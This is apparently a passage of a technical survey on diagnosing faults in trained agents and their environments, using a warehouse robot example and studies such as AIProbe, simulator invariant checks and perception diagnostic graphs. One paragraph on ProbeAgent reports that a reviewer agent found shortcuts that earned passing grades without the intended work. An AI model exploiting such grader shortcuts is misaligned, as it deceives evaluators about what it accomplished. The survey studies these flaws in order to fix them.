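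The first three tests together separate all six pairs of causes, and leaving out any one of them makes two columns identical. With these three tests, the column for O is all zeros, like that of a healthy robot. Engineers would blame the camera only because the original delivery failed and every later test passed. That inference relies on the exoneration assumption.

Retraining is the most expensive test and the easiest to misread. Whether the developers correct a faulty reward or reuse one that was already sound, the new robot learns from a sound reward in the old simulator, and it may learn either "green" or "go east". Success in the warehouse therefore doesn't show that the old reward was at fault, because the new robot may have learned the right rule by chance.

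Varying the door positions as well would remove the luck, because the robot should then succeed whether the fault was in R or L. But the test would then separate the same causes as the simulator test, at more than twelve times the cost. Only rescoring separates R from L, because it tests the reward code itself, and different rewards can produce the same behavior.

The table also shows why multiple faults are hard to isolate. Under Cordier and colleagues' rule, a combination of faults upsets every test that any of its members would upset. In the first three tests, all eight combinations that include R therefore have the same column as R alone. Four combinations share the column for L, two share the one for E, and only O by itself has an empty column. *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) describes strong isolability, a property that lets engineers isolate any number of simultaneous faults.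 It requires each fault to have its own test that responds to no other fault, and the robot has such a test only for R.

### Diagnosability over time

In a signature table, each test gives one result. In a running system, engineers see a log of events, and a fault can occur at any moment without appearing in the log. Meera Sampath and colleagues defined diagnosability for such systems in 1995. A fault is diagnosable if, within some fixed number of events after it occurs, every possible history that fits the log includes it, so engineers can be certain it happened.

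In a system with a finite number of states, a fault is undiagnosable exactly when two endless histories produce the same log and only one of them contains the fault. Sampath's method checks for this by building a diagnoser, a program that reads the log and tracks every state the system could be in, with and without the fault. The fault is undiagnosable if a faulty history and a healthy one can both continue forever without the diagnoser telling them apart. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems with Uncertain Observations* describes a faster check that researchers found later, the twin plant method, which runs two copies of the model side by side. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

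Suppose the robot's log records "collect" and "deliver" but not which door the robot used, and the camera starts swapping colors. The log alternates between "collect" and "deliver" both before and after the fault, so no one can detect the fault this way, however long they wait. If the warehouse installs a scanner at each door, the log will record the next delivery as "deliver, blue". This confirms the fault within two events, provided nothing else could have sent the robot to the blue door.

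Even with the scanner, no fixed n would work if the robot could stay, with no limit on how long, in a wing with only one door, where a color-swapping camera does no harm. To address this kind of problem, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, design the controller and the diagnostic system together. The warehouse could apply the same idea by scheduling at most ten deliveries in a row in that wing, which would expose the fault within 22 events.

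If the green door is always to the east in the training simulator, a policy that learned "go east" can produce the same log as one that learned "go to the green door". More training runs with that layout won't help distinguish the two policies, but a single run with the doors swapped can.

### Choosing the next test by expected information

When several tests could separate the remaining causes, engineers can choose the one that they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, built this rule into a program called the General Diagnostic Engine. It starts with a prior, the probability that each component is faulty before any test, which engineers get from the manufacturer or from past failures. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

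H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each possible measurement, the program works out how each outcome would change the probabilities, computes the entropy that would remain, and averages over the outcomes. It picks the measurement with the lowest average. De Kleer and Williams look only one measurement ahead, because comparing whole sequences would take too much computing.

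Suppose exactly one of the robot's components is faulty, with priors of 0.4 for R, 0.3 for L, 0.2 for E and 0.1 for O. The entropy is 1.85 bits. The trusted simulator separates {R, L} from {O, E}, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. With probability 0.7, the simulated robot goes to the blue door. R and L then have probabilities of 4/7 and 3/7, which leaves 0.99 bits.
2. With probability 0.3, it goes to the green door. E and O then have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which leaves 0.92 bits.
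3. The average remaining entropy is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.92, or about 0.97 bits, so the test gains 0.88 bits.

Giving the policy the true state separates O from the other causes but yields only 0.47 bits, since engineers already expect O not to be at fault. Rescoring separates R from the other causes and yields 0.97 bits, more than the simulator test, because a 40–60 split is closer to even than a 70–30 split. Retraining in the old simulator yields 0.23 bits if it has a 50% chance of success when R or L is at fault.

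The engineers should therefore begin by rescoring. If that rules out the reward, L has a probability of 1/2, E of 1/3 and O of 1/6, and the simulator is the best next test because it gains one bit of information. If the simulated robot succeeds, giving the policy the true state shows whether the cause is E or O. This plan takes 1.9 tests on average, while starting with the simulator always takes two.

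### Costs, noise and bad priors

De Kleer and Williams assume that every measurement has the same cost, and Siddiqi and Huang likewise define the cost of a diagnosis as the number of measurements. For a trained agent, one test may take an hour and another several days of computing. A simple correction is to divide each test's expected gain by the time it takes. Rescoring is still the best first test, at 0.97 bits per hour, but the best second test changes. Using the simulator gains 1 bit in 8 hours, or 0.13 bits per hour, while giving the policy the true state gains 0.65 bits in 2 hours, or 0.33 bits per hour. Running the shorter of these two tests first reduces the expected time to finish the diagnosis from 9 hours to 8 hours and 40 minutes.

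Noise reduces a test's value quickly. If the simulator is wrong 10% of the time, the expected gain from using it first falls from 0.88 to 0.46 bits, slightly less than the gain from a perfect test for O. Repeating a noisy test helps if its errors are independent. But a simulator with the wrong floor friction will make the same error every time, so a hundred runs may be no more informative than one.

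Bad priors waste time even when the tests are perfect. If the camera is at fault, the plan that starts with rescoring needs three tests to find it, while engineers who suspected the camera first could have found it with one. De Kleer and Williams show how sensitive the best measurement can be to the priors, using a row of four inverters with a wrong output. If each inverter has a 1% chance of failing, the best place to measure is the middle of the row. Raising the first inverter's chance to 2.5% moves the best place to that inverter's output.

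With noisy tests, bad priors can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a test for O is wrong 10% of the time and points to the camera. For a team with a prior of 10% for O, the probability rises to 50%, and a second, independent result that agrees raises it to 90%. A team with a prior of only 1% would reach 8% and then 45%. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when a candidate reaches a threshold such as 90%, and raising the threshold when a mistake would have serious consequences. After these two results, the first team would stop and repair the camera, while the second would still think the fault was probably elsewhere.

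One of their examples shows the danger of stopping early. In the circuit of multipliers and adders, they made M2 and A2 faulty so that the two errors canceled at A2's output. After three measurements, the program gave a 94% probability that A1 was the faulty component, although A1 was healthy. An engineer using the 90% threshold would have replaced it. The fourth measurement proved that M2 was faulty, and after the fifth, the program gave a 97% probability that M2 and A2 were both faulty. The program had started from a 1% chance of failure for each component and treated failures as independent, so it gave any double fault a very low initial probability.

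### Where learned systems strain the method

The priors for a newly trained agent come mostly from judgment, and its faults may not be independent. De Kleer and Williams note that they could extend their method to dependent faults, but this would require a lot of data. In a learned system, the dependence comes from training, because the policy adapts to the reward, observations and simulator it trains with.

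This adaptation can change entries in the signature table. The robot that developers retrained with a color-swapping camera delivers correctly, but it goes to the wrong door when given the true state, the reverse of what the table predicts for a camera fault. The table is therefore valid for only one trained policy, and engineers have to check it again after every retraining. The test can also mislead engineers if the network trained only on grainy camera pictures. It may respond badly to clean, computer-generated ones, and engineers would then wrongly rule out the camera.

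De Kleer and Williams assume that a measured quantity keeps its value and that faults are not intermittent, but a policy that samples its actions may behave differently each time in the same situation. If a faulty robot goes to the wrong door in 30% of deliveries, one correct delivery after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired robot would deliver correctly 70% of the time. Engineers would need nine correct deliveries in a row before the probability of an unrepaired robot doing as well fell below 5%. In *Spectrum-Based Sequential Diagnosis*, Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues allow for intermittent faults when choosing software tests, and they approximate the entropy to keep the computation manageable.

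Retraining breaks another of de Kleer and Williams's assumptions, that measuring the device does not affect it. Retraining produces a new policy, so the result is evidence about the training procedure and only indirectly about the robot that failed. The result also depends on the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the agent's random choices during training. To test whether the reward mattered, engineers would have to train several robots with the old reward and several with the corrected one, using different seeds.

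Suppose the old reward produces a good robot with 10% of seeds and the corrected reward with 50%. If engineers train one robot with each, there is only a 45% chance that the corrected reward succeeds and the old one fails. With ten robots for each reward, the corrected one produces more good robots 97% of the time. At 100 hours per run, that comparison takes 2,000 hours, while rescoring the recorded routes takes one hour.

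## Separating a faulty environment from a faulty agent

An agent may fail a task because it acted badly or because the task was impossible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that keeps failing to carry packages to a storage area. Its model may lack information about slippery tiles, or a new pallet may block every route. If the pallet is the cause, retraining will not help. The paper's method, AIProbe, distinguishes the two cases by giving the same task to an independent planner.

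### Comparing the agent with a planner

AIProbe needs a simulator in which it can run the agent, but no access to the agent's policy, reward or training data. It works in three steps:

1. It generates environments and tasks. An engineer lists the settings that may vary, such as the size of a grid or the number of obstacles, and gives a range for each. AIProbe divides every range into equal intervals and samples from each interval, a technique called Latin hypercube sampling. It chooses the start and goal of each task in the same way.
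2. A planner looks for a safe sequence of actions from start to goal. It can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's model or reward. It estimates the distance to the goal, tries random action sequences of about that length in the simulator, and continues from wherever they end. If a sequence ends in an unsafe state, it backs up and tries another.
3. AIProbe runs the agent on the same tasks. If the agent fails a task that the planner solved, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If no safe plan exists, it attributes the failure to the environment.

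Mehta and colleagues used five test domains: the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, a team of three agents that must occupy three landmarks without colliding, a two-legged walker, the game Flappy Bird, and Lava, a grid with deadly squares. In each domain they took an existing agent and made three defective versions. One lacked some state information, one had an incomplete reward, and one had both defects. In Lava, for example, the first version could not tell which squares contained lava, and the second received no penalty for entering them.

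The table gives the average results for 10,000 generated tasks. The last four columns count failures on tasks that the planner had solved.

| Domain | Solvable | Unsolvable | Original agent | Missing information | Incomplete reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |
| Three-agent team | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
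| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |

In Lava, the original agent solved every task that could be solved. It failed 6,815 of the 10,000 tasks, and the planner found no safe route in any of those. Without the planner's results, the failures could be mistaken for evidence of a terrible policy.

In the Lava row, all three defective agents failed the same number of solvable tasks, so the count shows that an agent is faulty but not whether the cause is its information or its reward. Mehta and colleagues did not design AIProbe to locate the modeling or training step responsible, because they regard the coarse diagnosis as a prerequisite for a finer one.

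The failure counts also do not measure how defective an agent is. In ACAS Xu, the defective agents failed less often than the original because their errors made the aircraft fly faster and cover more distance, which happened to avoid collisions. The ACAS Xu counts are unreliable as well, since the paper reports 54, 263 and 483 failures for the same original agent in separate experiments.

The researchers compared AIProbe with MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, two programs that search for failures by repeatedly altering test cases. AIProbe found more distinct failures in four of the five domains. For example, it found 139 with the three-agent team, against 85 for CureFuzz and 52 for MDPFuzz. In the fifth, Lava, CureFuzz found about 214,000 and AIProbe about 6,800, partly because CureFuzz could try far more cases in its 12 hours per run. But CureFuzz doesn't check whether a task is solvable, and the Lava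 agent failed none of AIProbe's solvable tasks, so most of the 214,000 may be impossible tasks.

### What the planner's result proves

A plan that succeeds in the simulator proves that the task is solvable there, because anyone can replay it. A failed search shows that a task is unsolvable only if it covered every possibility. Such an exhaustive search is feasible on Lava's grids, where AIProbe's planner and breadth-first search, which tries all short plans before longer ones, found the same number of solvable tasks.

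Separating the two is much harder in Flappy Bird. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's planner left 7,711 of 10,000 tasks undecided and labeled 817 impossible. Breadth-first search, given the same time, proved only 20 tasks impossible, so it is unclear how many of the 817 labels are right. Mehta and colleagues left the two-legged walker out of the attribution test. Its physics engine is not fully deterministic, so a plan that works once may fail when the simulator runs it again.

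Suppose engineers use AIProbe on the warehouse robot that went to the blue door. Nothing blocks the green door, so the planner reaches it and AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. The result would be the same for a wrong reward, a policy that learned "go east" or a camera that swaps colors, because the planner uses neither the reward nor the camera. AIProbe would attribute the failure to the agent even if a sloping floor caused it, provided the simulator included the slope, because the planner can find actions that compensate for it. The slope would violate the building's specification, but AIProbe classifies an environment as faulty only if no sequence of actions could succeed.

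If the simulated floor is level and the real one slopes, the planner and the robot both reach the green door in simulation, so AIProbe finds no failure to attribute. AIProbe can't test the simulator because the agent and the planner both depend on the simulator.

### Checking a simulator against physical laws

Engineers looking for faults in a simulator need a reference that doesn't come from running it. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) use physical invariants, formulas whose value must be zero or stay constant in a correct simulation. They planted faults in their own versions of two standard environments, Acrobot and Reacher. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint between the links, and Reacher is a two-link arm that moves its fingertip toward a target.

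In Reacher, the links have lengths ℓ₁ = 0.10 and ℓ₂ = 0.11, and the joint angles θ₁ and θ₂ determine the fingertip's horizontal position x:

x − ℓ₁ cos θ₁ − ℓ₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂) = 0

Suppose a programmer types 0.13 for the second length. When the arm is stretched along the horizontal axis, its fingertip is at 0.23 instead of 0.21, so the left side of the equation is 0.02 instead of zero. Another invariant, cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, still holds for both angles, so the engineer can tell that the error is in the arm's geometry and not in how the simulator reports its angles.

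The method has two stages. The first, screening, identifies the violated law by calculating each invariant's residual in the suspect simulator and in a healthy reference simulation, then testing whether the suspect's residual is larger. The second, attribution, looks for the constant responsible. It infers the suspect simulator's actual formula from its data, then varies one constant at a time in the correct formula to see which change reproduces it. In the Reacher example, it finds that ℓ₂/ℓ₁ is 1.3, while the specification gives 1.1. If no single constant explains the data, the method reports that instead of choosing the closest fit.

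Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael chose 15 faults in advance and planted them one at a time. Without measurement noise, screening detected all 15, identified the correct laws for each, and raised no false alarms on two healthy simulators. Seven of the faults were single wrong constants, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0. Attribution identified the right constant in all seven and recovered its value to about one part in ten million.

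Screening identifies the physical law that a fault violates, but not the faulty line of code. Nine of the 15 faults violate only the conservation of energy, so screening gives the same result for all nine. Attribution then separates the five that are wrong constants. The other four are a missing term in the equations of motion, an unplanned torque, a cruder integration method and a longer time step. For these four, attribution finds only that no single constant is to blame.

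Noise affects the second stage, attribution, the most. When the researchers added noise at a level of 0.001, screening still identified the right laws for 12 of the 15 faults, but attribution worked for only two of the seven constants. They therefore recommend attribution for simulators but not for logs from real hardware. Many environments have no suitable invariants. The method correctly found none for Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots whose feet strike the ground as they move.

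### How much the list of laws contributes

General-purpose statistical tests, applied to the raw states of the two simulators, did worse. Three such tests detected 10 to 12 of the 15 faults, but none could identify a violated law. Each also raised a false alarm on a healthy Acrobot simulator that differed from the reference only in its random seed, because different starting states produce different data even when the physics is the same.

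As a control, the researchers then ran one of these tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on the residual of each law instead of the raw states. This test checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. It localized 14 of the 15 faults. It missed one because the residual was constant within each simulator, and the test discards such data.

Finding the fault therefore depends mostly on the reference. Once engineers have a list of quantities that should be zero or constant, an ordinary test can find the one that isn't. A team with limited time would do better to write down more of the conditions that must hold in its simulator than to look for a more sophisticated test.

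Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also tested the method with slightly wrong laws. When they changed every coefficient by about 0.1%, the method localized one or two fewer of the 15 faults, and when they changed them by 10%, it localized only three to five. But the altered laws never caused a false alarm in 184 checks of healthy simulators, because the method compares the suspect's residuals with those of a healthy simulation, and an error in the law raises both. A correct simulator could still fail the test if engineers derived both the law and the reference simulation from the same wrong specification.

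### An audit of published simulators

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael looked for faults that nobody had planted by comparing 350 pairs of published releases across eleven reinforcement learning environments. They gave both releases in each pair the same starting states and actions, and found no change in the simulated physics. The results were bit-for-bit identical in 275 pairs.

In thirteen pairs, which simulate a double pendulum on a cart, the two releases differed only by rounding error after the first step (at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). They were far apart by the end of the run because the system is chaotic and multiplies any difference by ten roughly every 32 steps. An engineer who compared only the final states would have wrongly reported a change in the physics.

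The audit found a stale reading in Reacher's observation function. The observation contains the joint angles and the fingertip's position relative to the target. The simulator reads the angles after updating them, but the fingertip position dates from an earlier stage of the same step. The resulting mismatch is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, too small to affect training results, and one extra function call removes it. All six installed configurations had the same error, so comparing releases could not have revealed it. The researchers noticed it because the fingertip equation was off by far more than the angle identities in the same observation.

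A physical law is only a useful reference if the healthy simulator obeys it closely enough. Acrobot's default time step is 0.2, which causes numerical error that violates energy conservation more than a 30% error in a link's mass would. Screening can't localize even a 30% mass error at that step, but it can localize a 0.1% error when the step is reduced to 0.05.

Training results are a poor substitute for such checks. In another experiment, the researchers gave Acrobot agents an extra reward based on the pendulum's energy. Agents learned as quickly when the energy formula used double the correct mass for the second link as they did with the right formula.

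### Changing the environment until the expected behavior appears

An earlier method compares the agent's behavior with what a person expected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a simulated taxi that goes somewhere else first when an observer expects it to drive straight to its passenger. The method changes the model of the environment and retrains the taxi in it. Letting the taxi drive through walls makes no difference. Letting it drive without fuel sends it straight to the passenger, so the explanation is that the taxi needed fuel and the observer didn't know.

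The method requires a model of the environment, the agent's learning algorithm, the action the observer expects in certain states, and a list of permitted changes, called transforms. It searches for the smallest set of transforms after which the retrained agent takes the expected action in all of those states. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the list, and testing each one may require retraining the agent.

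Finkelstein and colleagues tested the method in 12 environments, combining at most three transforms. To save time, they started each retraining from the existing policy and tested transforms in groups, skipping the members of any group that had no effect. In one domain the basic search took more than seven times as long as this faster version. The faster version's lowest success rate in any single-agent domain was 84%. Rather than using human observers, the researchers generated the expected behavior by planning with incomplete information about the environment, so they knew in advance that missing information caused the mismatch.

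In the taxi example, the observer's expectation is wrong, and neither the agent nor the environment is faulty. The same would be true if someone expected Bista's drone to stay with its users when its battery was low. AIProbe and the physical invariants cannot detect this kind of mistake, because neither tests its own reference.

But the same transform would work if there were a real fault. If a programmer's error made the simulated taxi burn fuel ten times too fast, removing the need for fuel would again send the taxi straight to its passenger. The search shows that the behavior depends on fuel, but someone who knows how much fuel a taxi should use has to decide whether there is a fault.

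A transform that swaps the warehouse doors would make a robot that learned "go east" deliver correctly without repairing the robot. Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that for any two policies, some mapping of states and actions can make them match, so a match explains something only if the observer can understand the transform.

### When the reference is wrong or missing

Each of the three methods relies on a planner, a law or an expected policy that engineers trust. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *ProbeAgent* how such trust can be misplaced. They generate tasks for language-model agents, each with an automatic checker and a reference solution that serves the same purpose as AIProbe's planner. A task passes the first check if the reference solution succeeds and doing nothing fails.

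A working reference solution proves that a task can be done, but not that the environment grades it fairly. Over 1,451 rounds of building tasks, the first check rejected 349 candidates, and a second AI agent that reviewed the instructions and the checker rejected another 638 that had passed. In 565 rounds, the reviewer found a shortcut that earned a passing grade without the intended work. In 255, it found that the checker imposed a requirement the instructions never mentioned. For example, if a checker accepts only a file called "report_final" and the reference solution happens to use that name, the solution passes but an agent that picks another name fails. Anyone comparing the two would wrongly blame the agent for a fault in the environment.

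Often there is no reference to compare against, which software testers call the oracle problem (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026, *Gimitest*). One response is metamorphic testing, in which engineers specify how the results of two tests should be related without knowing the right result of either. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) applies this to learned policies by making a task easier. If the policy does worse on the easier version, the policy is at fault, because its result on the harder version shows that better was possible. This saves a great deal of work because it needs no planner, whereas deciding whether a policy is suboptimal in a given state is as hard as optimal planning (*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, 2023).

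The warehouse engineers could use this test without a simulator. If the robot reaches the green door with a pallet partly in its way but misses it after somebody removes the pallet, they can't blame the room. They still have to judge that the second task is easier, but that judgment is usually simpler to defend than a full specification. A robot that goes to the blue door in both cases would also pass the test, which illustrates Gross and colleagues' general point that metamorphic relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. In tests on robots that follow written instructions, *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) found that metamorphic relations caught poor movements that a check of the final goal missed, while the goal check remained effective at catching unfinished tasks.

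Engineers who have no law to check a simulator against can compare two versions of the simulator instead. In Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's experiments, directly comparing matched runs detected all 15 planted faults, even with noise, but could not identify a violated law. Unless engineers trust one of the versions, the comparison also doesn't show which one is wrong.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't show whether the agent or the environment is at fault, and the sensible label is "undecided". *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes separate labels for failures of the agent, the environment and the evaluator, among others, and lets a case remain contested. Its example is a shipment that one record system lists as sent and another does not. The warehouse robot's case would also be contested if the floor plan showed a level floor, the robot's motion data suggested a slope, and nobody had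 measured the floor yet.

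## Finding faults in what the agent observes

AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent whether the fault is in the agent's policy or its camera. To separate the two, engineers have to test the agent's observations, which can go wrong in three ways. A reading can be false, as when the warehouse robot's camera swaps green and blue. Information the task requires can be missing. Or the readings can all be correct but contain a cue that misleads the policy, such as a sign that hung beside the correct door throughout training and now hangs somewhere else. A language model can misread its situation in the same ways.

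### Wrong readings

A wrong reading can be detected only if something contradicts it. In the Reacher simulator, a geometric formula exposed the stale fingertip position. In a self-driving car, the contradiction usually comes from another sensor. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, organize such comparisons into a diagnostic graph. A car's perception system is the software that turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings. They represent it as a network of modules, such as the camera's obstacle detector, and outputs, such as the detector's list of obstacles. Each module and output has its own possible faults. For example, the detector may receive an image unlike any in its training data, and the list may lack an obstacle. The diagnostic graph links every test to the faults that could make it fail. Most tests compare two outputs, such as the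 camera's obstacles and the radar's. Other links encode background knowledge, such as the rule that a module is faulty if its output is.

If the camera and the radar disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The researchers infer the answer from all the test results together, and they tried three methods. The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains every failed test, much as Reiter's theory does. The probabilistic method gives each fault i that a test checks for a detection probability dᵢ and a false alarm probability aᵢ, so that

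P(test passes) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ) over the faults present × ∏ (1 − aᵢ) over the faults absent

It then searches for the most probable combination of faults. If d is 0.9 and a is 0.05 for both sensors, a test with a faulty camera still passes in 9.5% of cases (0.1 × 0.95). The learned method trains a graph neural network to predict the faulty parts directly from the graph and the test results.

### How many faults the sensors can reveal

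Comparisons between sensors can identify only so many faults. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapt a bound from older work on computers that check one another. Among n components, engineers can be sure of identifying up to t faulty ones only if

n ≥ 2t + 1

and at least t others check each component. A further condition rules out groups that check too few components outside themselves.

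Suppose the warehouse robot had three cameras, and engineers compared each pair's reports of the east door's color. Camera A reports green, while B and C report blue. If only one camera is faulty, it must be A, because it disagrees with both of the others. But if B and C came from the same bad batch and both swap green and blue, the door is really green and the three comparisons come out the same. Three cameras are enough to identify one faulty camera, but the robot would need five to identify two. With two cameras, engineers could detect a fault but not isolate it.

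Even with five processors in a ring, engineers can be sure of identifying only one fault if each processor checks only its neighbor.

The limit also depends on how much engineers can trust a passed test. In the driving system that Antonante and colleagues studied, engineers can identify up to five simultaneous faults if a test always fails whenever anything it checks is faulty. The limit drops to three if a test may pass when everything it checks is faulty, as with cameras B and C. It is zero if a passed test proves nothing, as the deterministic method assumed in the experiments. Inference may still give the right answer beyond the limit, but it is not guaranteed to.

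### Results from simulated driving

Antonante and colleagues tested the methods on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator that supplies the true position of every obstacle. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), and a fourth module combined their results. Eighteen tests compared the four obstacle lists in pairs to detect missing or invented obstacles, position errors above 2.5 meters and wrong labels. Ten scenarios, including an overturned truck and two turkeys in the road, produced 1,650 sets of test results. The table gives each method's accuracy in judging which faults were present.

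| Method | All faults | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Blame the less reliable sensor | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Deterministic | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Blame everything a failed test checks | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% |

Blaming the less reliable sensor comes within a point of the best method overall and beats it on modules. It uses only the test results and the designers' ranking of the sensors, which puts the radar first and the camera last. Much of the achievable accuracy therefore comes from knowing in advance which sensor is less reliable.

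The figures overstate how well all the methods perform. Most faults are absent at most moments, so a method can score well while missing many of the faults that do occur. The probabilistic method found only 67% of them. The researchers also split their data at random, so a test sample could come from within 0.3 seconds of a training sample. For detection alone, raising an alarm whenever any test failed was more accurate than the probabilistic method (89% against 77%), which sometimes dismisses a failed test as a false alarm.

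A new scenario, in which a deer crosses the road, is better evidence. Over ten runs in varying light and weather, the probabilistic method raised no false alarms and warned of the collision an average of 7.5 seconds ahead, and the car needed about one second to stop. But in the run described in detail, the alarm stopped for a few meters. The deer had left the radar's field of view and neither the camera nor the lidar detected it, so the camera and lidar outputs matched and no test failed.

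One bad sensor can also set off alarms in every module that uses its data. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) handles this on automated shuttles by recording which modules depend on which. When a sensor fails, the diagnostic software ignores the resulting errors in localization and perception.

A robot with only one sensor can sometimes diagnose faults by moving. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) simulate a spacecraft with a single camera near an asteroid in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*. The camera's images may be poor because the lens is broken, the craft is spinning, or the surface below is badly lit. Their method predicts how measures such as the number of trackable points would look under each fault, then chooses the movement that should make the predictions differ most. With severe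 faults, every method compared found the cause within 0.4 seconds. With mild faults, only the method that chose informative movements did. This method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, and engineers have to simulate or stage each fault beforehand.

### Missing information

Comparing sensors doesn't help if none of them carries the information that the task requires. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The color of the starting square, blue or red, indicates whether the reward is up or down at the far end of a corridor. The agent sees only the color of the square it is on, and the junction looks the same in both cases. A policy that depends only on the current observation therefore can't do better than chance there, however long training lasts.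 An agent that goes the wrong way half the time may still have the best possible policy for what it observes.

The direct test for an observation fault is to give the agent the true state. If a reading is false, engineers can pass the correct value to the existing policy, as they did when they bypassed the robot's camera. This usually doesn't work for missing information, because the policy has no input for it or never learned to use it, so engineers have to train a second agent that receives more of the state and compare the two.

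*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that observe different amounts of information. In its version of the game Battleship, the least informed agent observes only whether its last shot hit. Another observes a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, and a third also observes the ships. If the grid helps a lot, the agent had already received the information but had no memory to store it, so the policy needs to be repaired. If only seeing the ships helps, memory can't supply the missing information, and the agent needs another sensor, unless the task is meant to be uncertain, as Battleship is.

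A comparison that shows no benefit is harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues hid either the positions or the velocities of simulated walking robots from some agents. More often than not, agents with partial information and a memory beat memoryless agents with the full state, so the type of network mattered more than the missing information. Network width and the number of parallel simulations also changed the results. Engineers who don't hold all three constant could wrongly rule out an observation fault.

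Outside a simulator, the true state may be unknown. Allen and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require it. The test estimates an observation's value, the average return that follows it, in two ways. The first averages the returns that actually followed. The second adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation, which works only if each observation contains everything relevant to the future. If the two estimates differ, the observations are missing relevant information.

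Suppose that the correct turn is up after blue and down after red. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one 0, there is no discounting, and the policy goes up two times out of three. The actual average return is then 2/3 after blue and 1/3 after red. But both colors lead into the same-looking corridor, whose average value is 1/2, so the other estimate gives 1/2 for both. The two estimates differ by 1/6 for each color, which shows that the agent's observation in the corridor lacks information that affects the return.

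If the policy went up exactly half the time, every estimate would be 1/2 and the test would find no difference. But Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy produces a difference, almost all policies do. In some tasks, no policy does. For example, when an agent has to judge whether two successive colors match, neither color predicts anything by itself, and the estimates agree under every policy. Adding one bit of random memory almost always reveals the problem, but the test still doesn't show which information is missing.

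### Misleading cues

More information can also make an agent worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by imitating recordings of a human driver. Its images show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings very well, but it fails to brake when a pedestrian steps out and the light is still off. An identical network learns to brake for the pedestrian if the dashboard is hidden during training. The first network's error is called causal confusion because its policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what causes it.

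Scores on held-out recordings hide the fault. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks learned to drive with or without a record of the car's recent path. The networks with the record predicted the held-out demonstrations better but averaged 6.49 collisions, against 3.38 for those without it. One common form of the fault is the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a remedy.

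To test for reliance on a cue, engineers change that cue and leave everything else alone. For the brake light, they compute

Δ = π(brake | road, light on) − π(brake | road, light off)

A value near 1 means that the policy relies on the light, and values near 0 across many scenes mean that it doesn't. The recordings alone aren't enough for this comparison, because the light and the braking almost always occur together in them.

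De Haan and colleagues also use interventions to find out which inputs a policy should rely on. They train one network that works with any subset of its inputs switched off, run it with different inputs off, and estimate from the rewards how much each input helps or harms. On two simple control tasks, the method identified the true causes within tens of runs. It did worse when the researchers scrambled the inputs so that each one mixed causes with cues, which is a serious limitation for camera images. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) instead varies the starting state to find inputs to mask, without consulting an expert or using the reward.

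Some researchers instead blame covariate shift, in which the agent's small errors carry it into situations that the expert never recorded, where its errors grow. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes this dispute and calls the problem a standing hazard whatever its name, since no remedy for one form has been shown to work on another. Switching the light on or off in a scene from the expert's own recordings can help settle individual cases. If the agent's action changes, the cue is the likelier explanation, although the edited image is also slightly unfamiliar to the agent.

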